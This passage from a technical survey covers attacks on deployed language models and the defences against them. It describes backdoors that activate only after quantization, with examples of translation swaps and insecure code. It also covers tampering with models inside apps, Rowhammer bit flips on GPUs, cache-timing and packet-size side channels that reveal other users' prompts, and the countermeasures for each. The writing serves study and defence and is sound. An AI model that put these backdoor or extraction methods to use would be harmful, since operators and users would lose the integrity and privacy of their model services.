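Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, applied this method to two English-to-Ukrainian translation models, training them to swap the words for friend and enemy in military messages. At 16 bits, neither model swapped any of these words in the test. At 4 bits, the first swapped 82% of them and the second 85%. The second model's score on a standard measure of translation quality fell only from 33.4 to 31.3, so a general quality test could easily have missed the change. The messages were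 synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn than with real messages.

In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker can target k-quants, GGUF's most widely used quantization methods, without calculating exact intervals. K-quants had looked harder to attack because they choose scaling factors by optimizing over a block of weights, so a change to one weight can affect how its neighbours are rounded, and the attacker can't calculate the intervals exactly. The researchers approximated them by freezing the weights with the most influence on the scaling factors and letting each remaining weight move only between its original value and its rounded one.

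They tested this on three language models. At full precision, their altered version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote code without detectable security flaws at least 99.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the original model. An operator who compared the two on a security test would have picked the attacker's version. After quantization, the share of secure code fell to between 13.5% and 20%, depending on the format. They also prepared one model that misbehaved in nine GGUF formats. The person who quantizes such a model may be an honest volunteer who doesn't know that the conversion activates the hidden behavior.

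A different quantization method sometimes disables the attack. Dardini and colleagues prepared both translation models for an 8-bit format and then converted them to a 4-bit one. The share of swapped words fell from 86% to 5% in one model, but only from 84% to 46% in the other, so an operator can't rely on an unusual format for protection.

Another defence adds a little random noise to the weights before quantization, which pushes many of them across a rounding boundary. Egashira and colleagues found that this got the models writing secure code again, but the best amount of noise for one model was ten times that for another, and too much made the models less capable. An operator who doesn't know what the hidden behaviour is would struggle to find the right amount.

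Noise also does little against an attack that plants a few very large weights. Suppose a 4-bit format stores whole numbers from −7 to 7 and sets the scaling factor by the largest weight in each block. If the largest weight is 0.7, the scaling factor is 0.1. If the attacker replaces that weight with 70, the scaling factor becomes 10 and a weight of 0.234 rounds to zero. In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) found that such an attack succeeded 68% of the time after quantization and 59% with noise.

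Seo and colleagues' own defence reduced this to 0.3%. It runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts, compares each layer's output with what the original weights would have produced from the same input, and stores a correction for the differences. In their main tests, the full correction increased the average memory use of the quantized models from 2.81 to 4.90 GiB, which cancels much of the benefit of quantizing. A smaller correction needed only 2.90 GiB, but 7% of the large-weight attacks still succeeded. The defence relies on the full-precision model being harmless, and they didn't test it against attackers who design their changes to stay hidden on harmless prompts.

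### Tampering with a model in an app

An attacker can also take a model out of a finished app, change it and distribute the altered app. Huang and colleagues describe several ways to do this. DeepPayload adds a branch to the model's computation that changes the result when it detects a trigger in the input. Anyone who compares the model's structure with the original can see the extra branch.

BARWM keeps the model's structure and adjusts its weights so that the model reacts to an invisible pattern in an image. The attack generates a different pattern for each image. TYPHON rebuilds the read-only model as a writable copy and calculates new values for selected weights without training. It can make the model less accurate or give it a backdoor, but the attacker first has to work out which weights matter.

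Sponge poisoning makes a model drain a phone's battery faster and take longer to answer, without making its answers less accurate. Some AI accelerators save work by skipping zeros in a model's intermediate results. An attacker who controls part of the training data can choose examples that teach the model to produce fewer zeros, so the accelerator has to do more work. On a chip that doesn't skip zeros, the attack may have no effect.

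The evidence that these four attacks work on language models is weaker than the evidence for quantization backdoors. Researchers demonstrated DeepPayload and BARWM on image models, and Huang and colleagues don't mention a test of TYPHON or sponge poisoning on a language model. BARWM's invisible patterns have no obvious counterpart in text. Rewriting weights should be possible in any model, but a language model has so many weights that TYPHON's method of choosing which ones to rewrite may not work as well.

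Android accepts an app update only if it carries the original developer's signature, so it is difficult to spread an altered app as an update. People who install apps from unofficial sources don't have this protection, since a new installation can carry anyone's signature. An app that downloads its model separately also needs to check the model file, because the app's signature doesn't cover it.

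### Can someone alter the model after it has loaded?

Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip regularly refreshes every row, at least once every 32 milliseconds in the GDDR6 memory of many graphics chips (GPUs). Reading one row over and over makes the neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. An attack called Rowhammer causes these flips deliberately, and can change data that the attacker has no permission to write.

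Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia A6000. Flipping a bit took at least 12,300 activations of one row between refreshes. The memory's defence tracks heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but it could track only 16 rows in each bank (a section of the memory chip). They overloaded it by reading 17 or more rows in turn, and found eight bit flips in four banks.

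Flipping a single bit can ruin a model if it is the right bit. A 16-bit floating-point number has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the digits. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.234 becomes about 15,300. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar did this to five image classifiers. The models' accuracy, originally between 57% and 80%, fell to about 0.1% in the most damaging of 50 attempts on each. Flips among the ten digit bits had almost no effect.

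Language models are also vulnerable to a few well-chosen bit flips. *SBFA* (2025) reports an attack that needs only one flip, in either floating-point or quantized models. *TFL* (2026) describes a targeted attack with at most 50 flips, carried out with Rowhammer on a machine found to have about 5.5 million flippable bits. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) concerns mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parts. Flipping bits in the layers that choose these parts can make the model generate text endlessly, which wastes computing time much as sponge poisoning does.

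An attacker with only eight flippable bits has little chance of hitting a particular weight. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found far more flippable bits. Earlier GPU attacks read all rows about equally often, including decoy rows used only to distract the memory's defence. GPUThor reads the rows next to its target much more often than the decoys. It also spreads these reads across groups of threads, because the GPU would otherwise merge them into one. The table gives the flips per gigabyte for GPUThor and four earlier attacks, with error correction switched off.

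| Attack | Graphics card | Flips per GB |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

At GPUThor's rate on the A6000, the memory holding the 1.5 GB example model would contain about 172,000 flippable bits, or one in 70,000. An attacker who can influence where the weights go in memory has a good chance of placing an important bit in a cell that can be flipped.

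An attacker doesn't have to change the weights. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how to gain access to all of a GPU's memory by flipping bits in its page tables, which determine the memory each program may use. With that access, changing one instruction in Nvidia's cuBLAS, a library that does the arithmetic for many models, reduced accuracy from as much as 80% to zero, and a check of the weights would not have detected the change.

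Nvidia mainly recommended error-correcting memory to protect against Rowhammer. On these cards, every 16 bytes of data have one extra byte, which lets the GPU correct one flipped bit and detect two. Three flips can look like a single error, and the GPU then changes the wrong bit. Error correction stopped all the earlier attacks, but it takes up about 6% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests.

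GPUThor caused 94 detected errors and one undetected error in four banks of an A6000, even with error correction on. Each detected error stops every program on the GPU and forces a reset, and Lin and colleagues could cause about one an hour. They could also use some of these errors to take over the host machine, because programs keep running for about 10 milliseconds after the GPU detects an error. Finding suitable bits took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes on the GPU.

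These attackers must be able to run their own programs on the GPU. Customers who only send prompts can't do that, but a tenant who rents time on a shared GPU can, and so can malicious code from a model file. GPUThor caused no flips on the tested cards with HBM, the memory in Nvidia's large data-centre GPUs, or on newer cards with GDDR6. Later attacks may still work on those cards, since GPUHammer found only eight flips on a type of card where GPUThor later found more than 14,000 per bank.

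The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August 2026. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for researchers, points out that GPUThor has no CVE number. Operators who look only for CVE numbers will therefore miss it.

### What each check misses

A hash can show whether a model file has changed, since changing even one bit gives a completely different hash. The operator needs a trustworthy copy of the correct hash, because an attacker who can replace the file on a website can often replace the hash beside it. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

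A signature proves where a model came from, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves well. An attacker can sign a model that contains a quantization backdoor, and an honest volunteer can sign the converted copy. The signature also has to cover the template and configuration files, which many formats store separately from the weights.

| Check | What it can establish | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
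| Data-only format | The weights contain no instructions to run | Templates, bugs in the loader, altered weights |
| Sandboxed template | The template can't run commands, unless the sandbox has a flaw | Instructions that the template adds to prompts |
| Hash | The file matches a known copy | Anything wrong with that copy; changes in memory |
| Signature | The holder of a key approved the file | A malicious or deceived signer; a stolen key |
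| Test of the quantized version | The model behaves well on the inputs tried | Triggers and behaviours that nobody tested |
| Error-correcting memory | The GPU corrects single flips and detects double ones | Some triple flips; the short delay after a double flip |

The operator should run these checks in the order the model is prepared, starting with the original publisher's signature. The operator then quantizes the model with a fixed version of the software and tests the result on the engine that will serve it. Comparing the original and quantized models' answers to the same prompts is especially useful, because a quantization backdoor makes the answers differ. The operator then signs the tested file, and the engine checks that signature each time it loads the model. Quantizing in-house prevents tampering by an outside converter, but it can still activate a backdoor in the original, so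 the test is necessary even when every signature is valid.

Once the model is running, the safest measure against Rowhammer is not to share the GPU with strangers. Where sharing is unavoidable, Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature can give customers separate parts of the memory, which Lin, Qu and Saileshwar say would prevent one customer from using GPUHammer to tamper with another's data. Operators can also watch for a sudden rise in the GPU's count of corrected errors, although the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. Regularly sending the model a few prompts with known answers would reveal damage as severe as GPUBreach's change to cuBLAS, which a checksum of the weights would miss. These prompts probably wouldn't reveal a targeted change that affects only a few answers.

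## Keeping one user's text from another on a shared server

A server can run the right model with intact weights and still reveal one customer's text to another. Zhao and colleagues got an answer containing a value from someone else's request because of a bug that developers could fix. But timing attacks work even when the KV cache functions as designed. The attacker only has to time replies to their own requests and doesn't need to intercept anyone's encrypted traffic.

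### How a faster reply reveals a prompt

Suppose a bank's assistant builds each prompt from 2,000 tokens of fixed instructions, followed by an account number and a month. When an employee asks about an account, the engine caches its results for that prompt. An attacker who knows the template sends it with a guessed account number, asks for one token of output and times the reply. The engine reuses its cached results for the instructions whether or not the guess is right. If it is right, the engine also reuses the results for the account number, so the first token arrives slightly sooner.

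An attacker who doesn't know another user's text can guess it piece by piece. They try different openings until one gets a faster reply, keep that opening, and then try continuations. One wrong piece stops the attack, because the engine reuses only text that matches from the beginning of the prompt.

The difficulty of guessing another user's text depends on how many tokens the server matches at once. SGLang can match a single token, while vLLM matches only whole 16-token blocks. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, calculates that an unknown 16-token block has about 10⁸³ possible values with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. If an attacker knows everything in the block except an eight-digit account number, only 10⁸ possibilities remain. An attacker who wants to know whether someone asked about one particular account has a single value to test. Large blocks therefore protect free text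 far better than they protect forms and templates.

### How many measurements an attacker needs

Addagada measured the time to the first token on an Nvidia A100 running a 7-billion-parameter model. With an opening of 2,119 tokens, it took 149.6 milliseconds (ms) when the opening was new and 32.8 ms when it was in the cache. Caching the whole opening saved 116.8 ms, or about 0.055 ms per token.

Assume that every token saves the same amount of time, and that the network and other customers' requests add random noise with standard deviation σ. The attacker knows the typical times for a hit and a miss, averages n measurements, and counts the guess as a hit if the average falls below the midpoint. If a hit saves d milliseconds, an error rate of 1% in each direction requires about

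n = (2 × 2.33 × σ / d)²

measurements. The table uses noise of 0.1 ms for a quiet local network and 10 ms for a connection over the internet. Both values are assumptions.

| Text matched | Time saved | Measurements at 0.1 ms noise | Measurements at 10 ms noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 0.055 ms | about 70 | about 700,000 |
| 16 tokens | 0.88 ms | 1 | about 2,800 |
| 2,119 tokens | 117 ms | 1 | 1 |

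Recovering a prompt token by token is feasible in a laboratory but nearly hopeless over a noisy connection. Checking whether someone has sent a particular long document is easy in both cases.

Repeating a measurement is also harder than the formula suggests, because the attacker's first guess enters the cache and makes a second try fast whether or not the victim ever sent that text. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) pushed the old entries out of SGLang's cache in about five seconds by sending 15 irrelevant requests of about 200 tokens each. At that rate, 2,800 measurements of a single guess would take almost four hours.

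Clearing the cache removes the victim's text too. This hardly matters if the target is a chatbot's system prompt, because the attacker can reload the prompt into the cache by sending the chatbot a message. But another user's private question won't return to the cache unless that user sends it again, so the attacker may get only one measurement.

### Attacks in the laboratory

On a local network, Song and colleagues attacked a chatbot that had a secret system prompt. The attacker could chat with it normally and also send raw prompts to the SGLang engine behind it. With a single measurement, the attacker recognised 88% of one-token cache hits but mistook 10% of misses for hits. With ten measurements, these figures improved to 99% and 0.3%.

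Researchers trained a language model on similar system prompts to suggest the next token, and needed an average of 5.57 guesses for each token recovered. For every guess, they timed the guessed prompt ten times and a deliberately wrong prompt ten times for comparison, for a total of about 111 queries per token.

The 89% success rate is for individual tokens, not complete prompts. Even in the more successful half of the 200 prompts, the attack recovered an average of only 11.6 tokens per prompt. The longest recovered text had 81 tokens. The attack usually stopped because its model, which had 8 billion parameters and was trained for a few hours, failed to suggest the right token within 80 attempts. A stronger model would probably recover more.

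*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presented another attack, PromptPeek. According to Song and colleagues, it exploits the order in which SGLang handles waiting requests. SGLang gives priority to the request with the longest opening already in the cache, so an attacker can submit many guesses together and see which one it answers early. Network noise should interfere less with this method, because the attacker compares the order of the answers instead of measuring differences of fractions of a millisecond.

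*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists PromptPeek's success rates as 99% for a user's input, 98% for a template and 95% for a whole prompt. PromptPeek needed 148 to 306 requests per token.

A third attack, InputSnatch, starts from a known template and fills in the missing fields. Addagada reports that it recovered 62% of disease names but only 13.5% of symptom descriptions under realistic limits on time and requests. Disease names come from a fairly short list, whereas patients can describe symptoms in many different ways.

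InputSnatch also attacks semantic caches, which store finished answers and return them when someone asks a similar question. Its success rate ranged from 43% to 100% across thirteen areas of law. A cache hit returns in milliseconds instead of seconds, so an attacker can recognise it despite considerable noise.

Song and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use such a cache to link a named person to a medical condition. One probe detected 81% of the matching requests, and five probes detected 95%. Five probes also falsely flagged 15% of requests about the same person with a different condition, so a fast response does not prove that a request linked the person to the suspected condition.

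### What happened on commercial services

Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024 (*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, 2025). One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters. A second account then sent a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending. The researchers timed 250 such replies and compared them with 250 replies to entirely new prompts. They counted a difference as caching only if the probability of getting it by chance was below one in 100 million, with stricter limits where they ran several tests.

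Researchers detected caching at eight providers. Unrelated customers shared a cache at seven of them: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI, this sharing affected a model that converts text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's shared cached text only within a customer's organisation.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days to respond before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or documenting their caching policy. OpenAI fixed the problem in its text-conversion model.

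The audit showed that one customer could detect another's long prompt, but Gu and colleagues could not extract an unknown prompt. They couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token, and their own guesses contaminated the cache. For short prompts, they could distinguish cache hits from misses little better than chance. They don't rule out a practical extraction attack, and they expect known templates with private fields to be easier targets.

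Gu and colleagues found no measurable time difference on DeepSeek's service, even though it reported cache hits. Song and colleagues did find one, probably because they used documents of about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens. They built a document summariser on the service and had one user check which of 200 documents another had uploaded. Counting any reply within two seconds as a hit, they identified the uploaded documents with 89% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The attack worked over the internet and required only one measurement per document.

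DeepSeek keeps each customer's cache separate, but this didn't protect the summariser's users because they all reached DeepSeek through the developer's account. Many apps work this way. A developer can separate the users without the provider's help by starting each prompt with a random identifier for the user. Each user then has to wait for the model to process the app's instructions at least once.

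Heavy traffic makes the attack harder. In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) sent requests to a 13-billion-parameter model at increasing rates. The time difference between hits and misses shrank and eventually disappeared, because requests spent most of their time waiting in a queue. A newer graphics chip also reduced the difference, while larger models and longer openings increased it. Operators shouldn't rely on heavy traffic for protection, since an attacker can try again when the server is quiet.

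Large providers now mostly keep customers' caches separate. Pennas and colleagues report that OpenAI separates them by organisation, Anthropic by workspace, Azure by subscription and Amazon Bedrock by account. vLLM still shares its cache among all callers by default, so companies that run it on their own servers have to change the default themselves.

### The price of separate caches

The simplest defence is to give each tenant a separate cache. vLLM can do this with a salt, an extra value that goes into the hash of a prompt's first block. Because vLLM chains the hashes, a different salt changes the hash of every block in the prompt. Two tenants can then send identical text without sharing cached results. vLLM's developers added the option after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, which concerned this timing leak.

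The gateway should set the salt, since it can identify the caller. Addagada's proposed system, KVGov, calculates the salt from the customer's identity and a secret key, so nobody can guess another customer's salt. The calculation adds 1.3 microseconds to each request. In 1,000 simulated trials the salt stopped every attack, but this result follows from the assumption that different salts never produce matching hashes, and it doesn't show that a real server would apply the salts correctly.

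The main drawback of separate caches is that the server must process the same text again for each tenant. In tests by Chu and colleagues, they increased the time to the first token by 2% to 9% with a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8% to 39% with a 70-billion-parameter model. In long conversations with still larger models, the increase was 50% for Qwen3-235B and 118% for DeepSeek-R1. Gu and colleagues expected only a small loss in performance, because strangers seldom send prompts with long identical openings. Chu and colleagues found that reuse between users ranged from 9% to 63% in three collections of prompts. Operators should therefore measure reuse in their own traffic before deciding that separate caches would slow their service too much.

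KVGov also has a faster design, which applies the salt only after the common instructions. Addagada estimates that this saves 93% as much time as full sharing if 2,000 of the 2,119 tokens are common to all users. vLLM doesn't yet have the setting this requires, and Addagada hasn't measured the result on a real server.

Addagada argues that an attacker gains nothing useful from unsalted instructions, since everyone's prompt begins with them. That is true only if the instructions are public. Song and colleagues' attack targeted such instructions, so companies that keep theirs secret need to salt them too.

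The provider can also delay replies after a cache hit until they take as long as a miss. Gu and colleagues point out that the provider would still save computing time. But customers would lose most of the benefit, and the delay would also have to hide the order of replies to stop PromptPeek. Running the engine in a trusted execution environment doesn't remove the leak, since the attacker needs only the response time.

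### Can the server recognise sensitive text?

Some defences try to share harmless text and keep the rest private. Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, treats every new cache block as private at first. It then uses fixed rules to find patterns such as phone numbers, and a 1-billion-parameter model to check text that the rules don't catch. Unclear cases go to the model that answers customers' requests. SafeKV shares a block with all users only after it passes these checks, which run in the background. In the long conversations, SafeKV reduced the extra delay from 50% to 12% with Qwen3-235B and from 118% to 34% with DeepSeek-R1. Across the tests, its throughput was 1.36 to 2.66 times that of separate caches.

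*CachePrune* (Wu, Li et al., 2026) removes sensitive tokens individually and shares the remaining segments between users if they are long enough, normally at least 128 tokens. A later prompt can reuse a segment at any position, but a token's stored results depend on the text before it, so the engine recalculates a quarter of the tokens in each reused segment. On meeting transcripts, CachePrune reduced the time to first token from 1,554 to 342 ms and raised throughput from 0.64 to 2.92 requests per second, compared with a server that reused nothing between requests. Answer quality fell slightly on two of the three datasets. The paper doesn't show how much faster CachePrune is than separate caches, which let each user reuse their own text.

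Both systems depend on a detector that misses some sensitive text. Wu, Li and colleagues found that an attacker could recover none of the tokens marked as sensitive, because CachePrune never shares them. When they removed the marks from up to 20% of the sensitive tokens, the attacker could recover more of the sensitive tokens directly.

SafeKV's rules alone were less than 40% accurate. The small model was about 97% accurate on simple examples, but only about 50% on longer prompts where the context made the text sensitive. DeepSeek-R1 was over 90% accurate on those prompts, but SafeKV uses the larger model only when the small one has low confidence. If the small model is confident but wrong, nothing corrects the mistake before the text is shared.

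Pennas and colleagues found that their own version of SafeKV missed statements such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which imply a medical condition without naming it. Chu and colleagues tested a detector with a reported accuracy of 99.4%, and it found only 33.4% of the personal data in 16 categories that were new to it.

Even a perfect detector of private text would not fully solve the problem, because the fact that someone sent a text can be sensitive even when the text is harmless. A public company's annual report contains no private information, so SafeKV could reasonably share it, but a competitor might learn a lot from knowing that an investment firm had just uploaded it. Song and colleagues' attack on the summariser reveals whether someone has uploaded a particular document.

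As a second defence, SafeKV makes a shared block private again if its pattern of reuse looks suspicious. Chu and colleagues' paper describes the trigger as a high ratio of different users to cache hits in one place and a low ratio in another. The discrepancy matters because an attacker who spreads guesses over many accounts raises the ratio, while one who sends them all from a single account lowers it.

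Operators can avoid relying on a detector by treating everything a user enters as private and sharing only text they have approved. CachePrune supports this policy. Wu, Li and colleagues examined one collection of prompts in which users had written only 8.8% of the text, so most of it could be shared. Operators still have to be careful with documents the system retrieves for a user, since these can reveal what the user asked about.

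CacheSolidarity, by Pennas and colleagues, tracks which user created each cache block, regardless of what the text means. It flags a block when a second user reuses it. Other users can still reuse the flagged block, but can't continue from it into blocks that belong to someone else. In the bank example, once two employees have used the same instructions, an attacker can reuse the instructions but can't test account numbers. Its time to first token was up to 30% lower than with separate caches, and its checks added only 0.007 ms per request.

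This defense doesn't protect secrets in the first block of a prompt. It also doesn't stop an attacker whose first guess is right if nobody else has reused that opening. Pennas and colleagues estimate that an attacker could recover a secret on the first try in about 3% of prompts, but their estimate comes from a small language model filling in missing words. An attacker who already suspects that someone has a particular illness needs only one guess, and would be right much more often.

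| Defence | What different users share | Reported performance | What can still leak through the cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Nothing | First token 2% to 118% later than with full sharing | Nothing between tenants |
| KVGov with a later salt | Common instructions | Estimated to keep 93% of the time saved by sharing | The instructions |
| SafeKV | Text judged harmless | 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches | Text judged wrongly; who used which public document |
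| CachePrune | Segments without marked tokens | First token up to 4.5 times sooner than with no reuse | Unmarked sensitive text; who used which public document |
| CacheSolidarity | Text up to the point where users' prompts diverge | First token up to 30% sooner than with separate caches | Secrets in the first block; some correct first guesses |

The performance figures come from different models and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the defences. For medical or legal text, separate caches are the best choice, and Pennas and colleagues themselves call full isolation the only reliable option where security must be absolute. A service with long public instructions can share those and keep everything else separate. This approach is simpler than SafeKV and was slightly faster when Chu and colleagues tested both on prompts with the same long instructions.

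### Interference inside a batch

Information can still leak between tenants with separate caches, because the engine processes their requests together in a batch. In most models this doesn't let one request influence another's answer, but it can in some mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their parts (the experts). In one design, each expert processes a fixed number of tokens, taken from those with the highest scores in the whole batch. One tenant's tokens can then displace another's and change the other tenant's answer.

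*Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) used this effect to recover a victim's prompt. The attacker puts a guess at the victim's next token into a request and adds other tokens until the expert has only one place left. If the guess is right, the two matching tokens have equal scores and compete for that place. The outcome changes the attacker's own answer, which reveals the match.

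The attack took about 100 queries per token on a two-layer version of the Mixtral model. The attacker's request had to be in the same batch as the victim's every time, which would be very hard to arrange on a busy public service. Developers can prevent the attack by choosing experts separately for each request, so that other users' tokens don't affect the choice. This may spread the work less evenly among the experts, which can slow the server.

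### Data left in GPU memory

In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics chips from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. The affected chips did not clear their local memory, a small, fast store for intermediate results, between programs. An attacker who could run a program on the same chip could read what the previous program had left there. On one AMD card, about 181 MB leaked for each question to a 7-billion-parameter model running in llama.cpp, enough to reconstruct the answer.

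As with Rowhammer, an attacker can't exploit this flaw just by sending prompts. It mattered where people rented time on the same chip, and on phones and computers where a malicious app could use the chip. The researchers found no such leak on the Nvidia chips they tested, and most shared model servers used Nvidia chips.

Apple fixed the flaw in its A17 and M3 chips, but a MacBook Air with the older M2 chip was still vulnerable when Trail of Bits published its findings. Qualcomm and Imagination released updates for affected products, and AMD announced an optional driver mode that clears the memory between programs. Developers can also have their own software overwrite local memory after each computation, though this slows the software down.

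## Hiding what encrypted traffic reveals

A network observer, such as a café's Wi-Fi operator, an internet provider or a government, can learn about a conversation just by recording its encrypted packets, without an account on the server or access to its hardware. Other tenants on the server, by contrast, have to send it guesses.

### How packet sizes reveal word lengths

Web services encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. An encrypted TLS message is normally as long as the original plus a constant. If an answer is sent in one piece, an observer learns little more than its total length. But most chatbots stream their answers, and many send each token in a separate message. Since a token is often a whole word with the space before it, an observer can work out many word lengths from the message sizes.

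Take the sentence "I need more details about your rash." Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *NetEcho*, found that DeepSeek's chatbot added 102 bytes of fixed data to each token. At that rate, an observer would see these sizes:

| Token | I | need | more | details | about | your | rash | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, including the space | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Message size in bytes | 103 | 107 | 107 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 107 | 103 |

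The observer subtracts 102 from each size to get the word lengths. Some services resend the whole answer so far with every new token. For these, the observer subtracts each message's size from the next one's. The observer also sees the pauses between messages, which depend on how the model generates text and how busy the server and network are.

### Reconstructing answers from word lengths

Many different sentences share the same sequence of word lengths. Even if an attacker knows that a sentence reads "She has a … and a …", with a four-letter and a five-letter noun missing, there are almost 800,000 ways to complete it. Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, narrowed the possibilities by training language models to translate lengths into text. They used GPT-4's answers, which often begin with the same phrases. One model reconstructed the opening of an answer,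 and a second used each reconstructed passage as context for the next.

In a test on 10,000 answers, the attack recovered the topic of 54.5% of the openings, matched 29% very closely, and got every character right in 14%. For whole answers, it recovered the topic of 38% and got every character right in only 0.3%. When the researchers trained the attack's model on general web text instead of GPT-4's answers, it recovered the topic of only 5% of openings.

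The standard for "recovering the topic" was loose. If the model reconstructed a sentence about alcohol and liver function as one about alcohol and sleep, that counted as a success. An eavesdropper would learn that the user had asked about alcohol, but could be wrong about the health concern.

On real traffic, the attack recovered the topic of 38% of response openings from ChatGPT's website and 18% from OpenAI's API, which sent tokens in pairs. Weiss and colleagues also found the leak at Microsoft, Anthropic and several smaller companies, but not in Google's Bard or GitHub Copilot. They warned the affected companies. Cloudflare, which hosts models for developers, responded in March 2024 by adding a string of random length to each streamed message, as it described in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*.

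### Recognising a topic

An eavesdropper may only want to know who is asking about a forbidden subject. In *Whisper Leak*, Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers to detect such questions from the sequence of packet sizes and pauses, without trying to reconstruct any words. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering and sent each one 100 times to 28 models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They tested the classifiers on 20 versions held out from training.

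The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of target conversations that the classifier finds. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and random guessing would have scored about 50%. The best classifier scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, usually from packet sizes alone. Sending tokens in groups gave only limited protection. The attack still scored 84% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which sent about 18 tokens at a time.

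### How many alarms would be false?

About half the conversations in this experiment concerned money laundering, but on a real network the share would be tiny. Suppose an internet provider watches a million conversations, of which 100 concern the topic. Its detector finds half of them and raises a false alarm on one in 2,343 of the others. The provider then gets 50 correct alarms and about 427 false ones, so only 10.5% of its alarms are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, there would be almost 10,000 false alarms, and only 0.5% of all alarms would be correct.

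McDonald and Bar Or report this same 10.5% for four models, at the same recall and rarity. The figure probably comes from a single false alarm among 2,343 unrelated questions, since that number is a fifth of those they collected. For eight other models they project a precision of 100%, because the test produced no false alarms. But with only 2,343 unrelated conversations, the test can't rule out a false-alarm rate as high as one in 780. At that rate, the provider would get about 1,280 false alarms for its 50 correct ones. McDonald and Bar Or warn that the projections depend on limited data.

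The unrelated questions were also easy to tell apart from the target because they covered subjects like rainbows and coding courses. An answer about whether tax evasion is illegal would probably be much more like one about money laundering. *SkillWatermark* (2026) objects more broadly to such classifiers on the grounds that an attacker can't be sure a victim's prompt will resemble the ones collected for training.

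But a government might accept 10% precision if it used the alarms to choose 477 people out of a million for closer surveillance. It could also wait for several alarms about the same person. In a larger experiment with 121,111 conversations, McDonald and Bar Or found that their classifiers kept improving with more data.

### What correct guesses reveal

Speculative decoding makes a model answer faster. A small model, or a simpler method such as looking up phrases in a database, drafts the next few tokens. The large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. It accepts predictable phrases more often than unusual ones. If the server sends all the tokens from one pass together, a large packet shows that the model accepted much of the draft.

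In the example sentence, the server might send "I", then "need more", then "details about your", and finally "rash" with the full stop. Suppose the provider has padded every token to 16 bytes to hide the word lengths. Apart from the fixed data, the packets are 16, 32, 48 and 32 bytes long, so an observer can still see that they contain one, two, three and two tokens.

Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues tested in *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (2024) whether this pattern reveals which question a user asked. Their attacker knows the 50 medical questions that a chatbot's users might ask, sends each one up to 30 times and trains a classifier on the packet sizes. With little randomness in the answers (a temperature of 0.3), the classifier identified the question in 78% to 100% of new conversations, depending on the drafting method, compared with 2% for guessing.

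The 78% came from a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the user. The figure fell to 24% at a temperature of 1.0, because the same question then produced more varied answers. An earlier method that used only the pauses between packets reached 14% on the same server, and 6% under simulated heavy load.

Real users don't choose from a list of 50 questions. When the attacker trained on a separate list of common diseases, the classifier predicted a disease with similar symptoms in 23% to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing. This attack is much weaker, but still worrying for a medical service.

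Speculative decoding can also leak data to a customer. One method, REST, drafts from a database of earlier text, and tokens that arrive together must appear in that database. Wei and colleagues extracted about 200,000 different sequences in three hours by asking for text that continued phrases they had already found. Providers can prevent this by drafting only from public text.

Zhang and colleagues combined token counts with character lengths to reconstruct both sides of a conversation. Their attacker collects conversations from the same application, finds those with traffic most similar to the target's, and has a language model write text that fits the observed sizes. They report recovering about 70% of the information in medical and legal conversations. The researchers built the prompts from structured datasets, which favoured the attacker, and free conversation would probably be harder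 to recover.

### Agents leave a longer record

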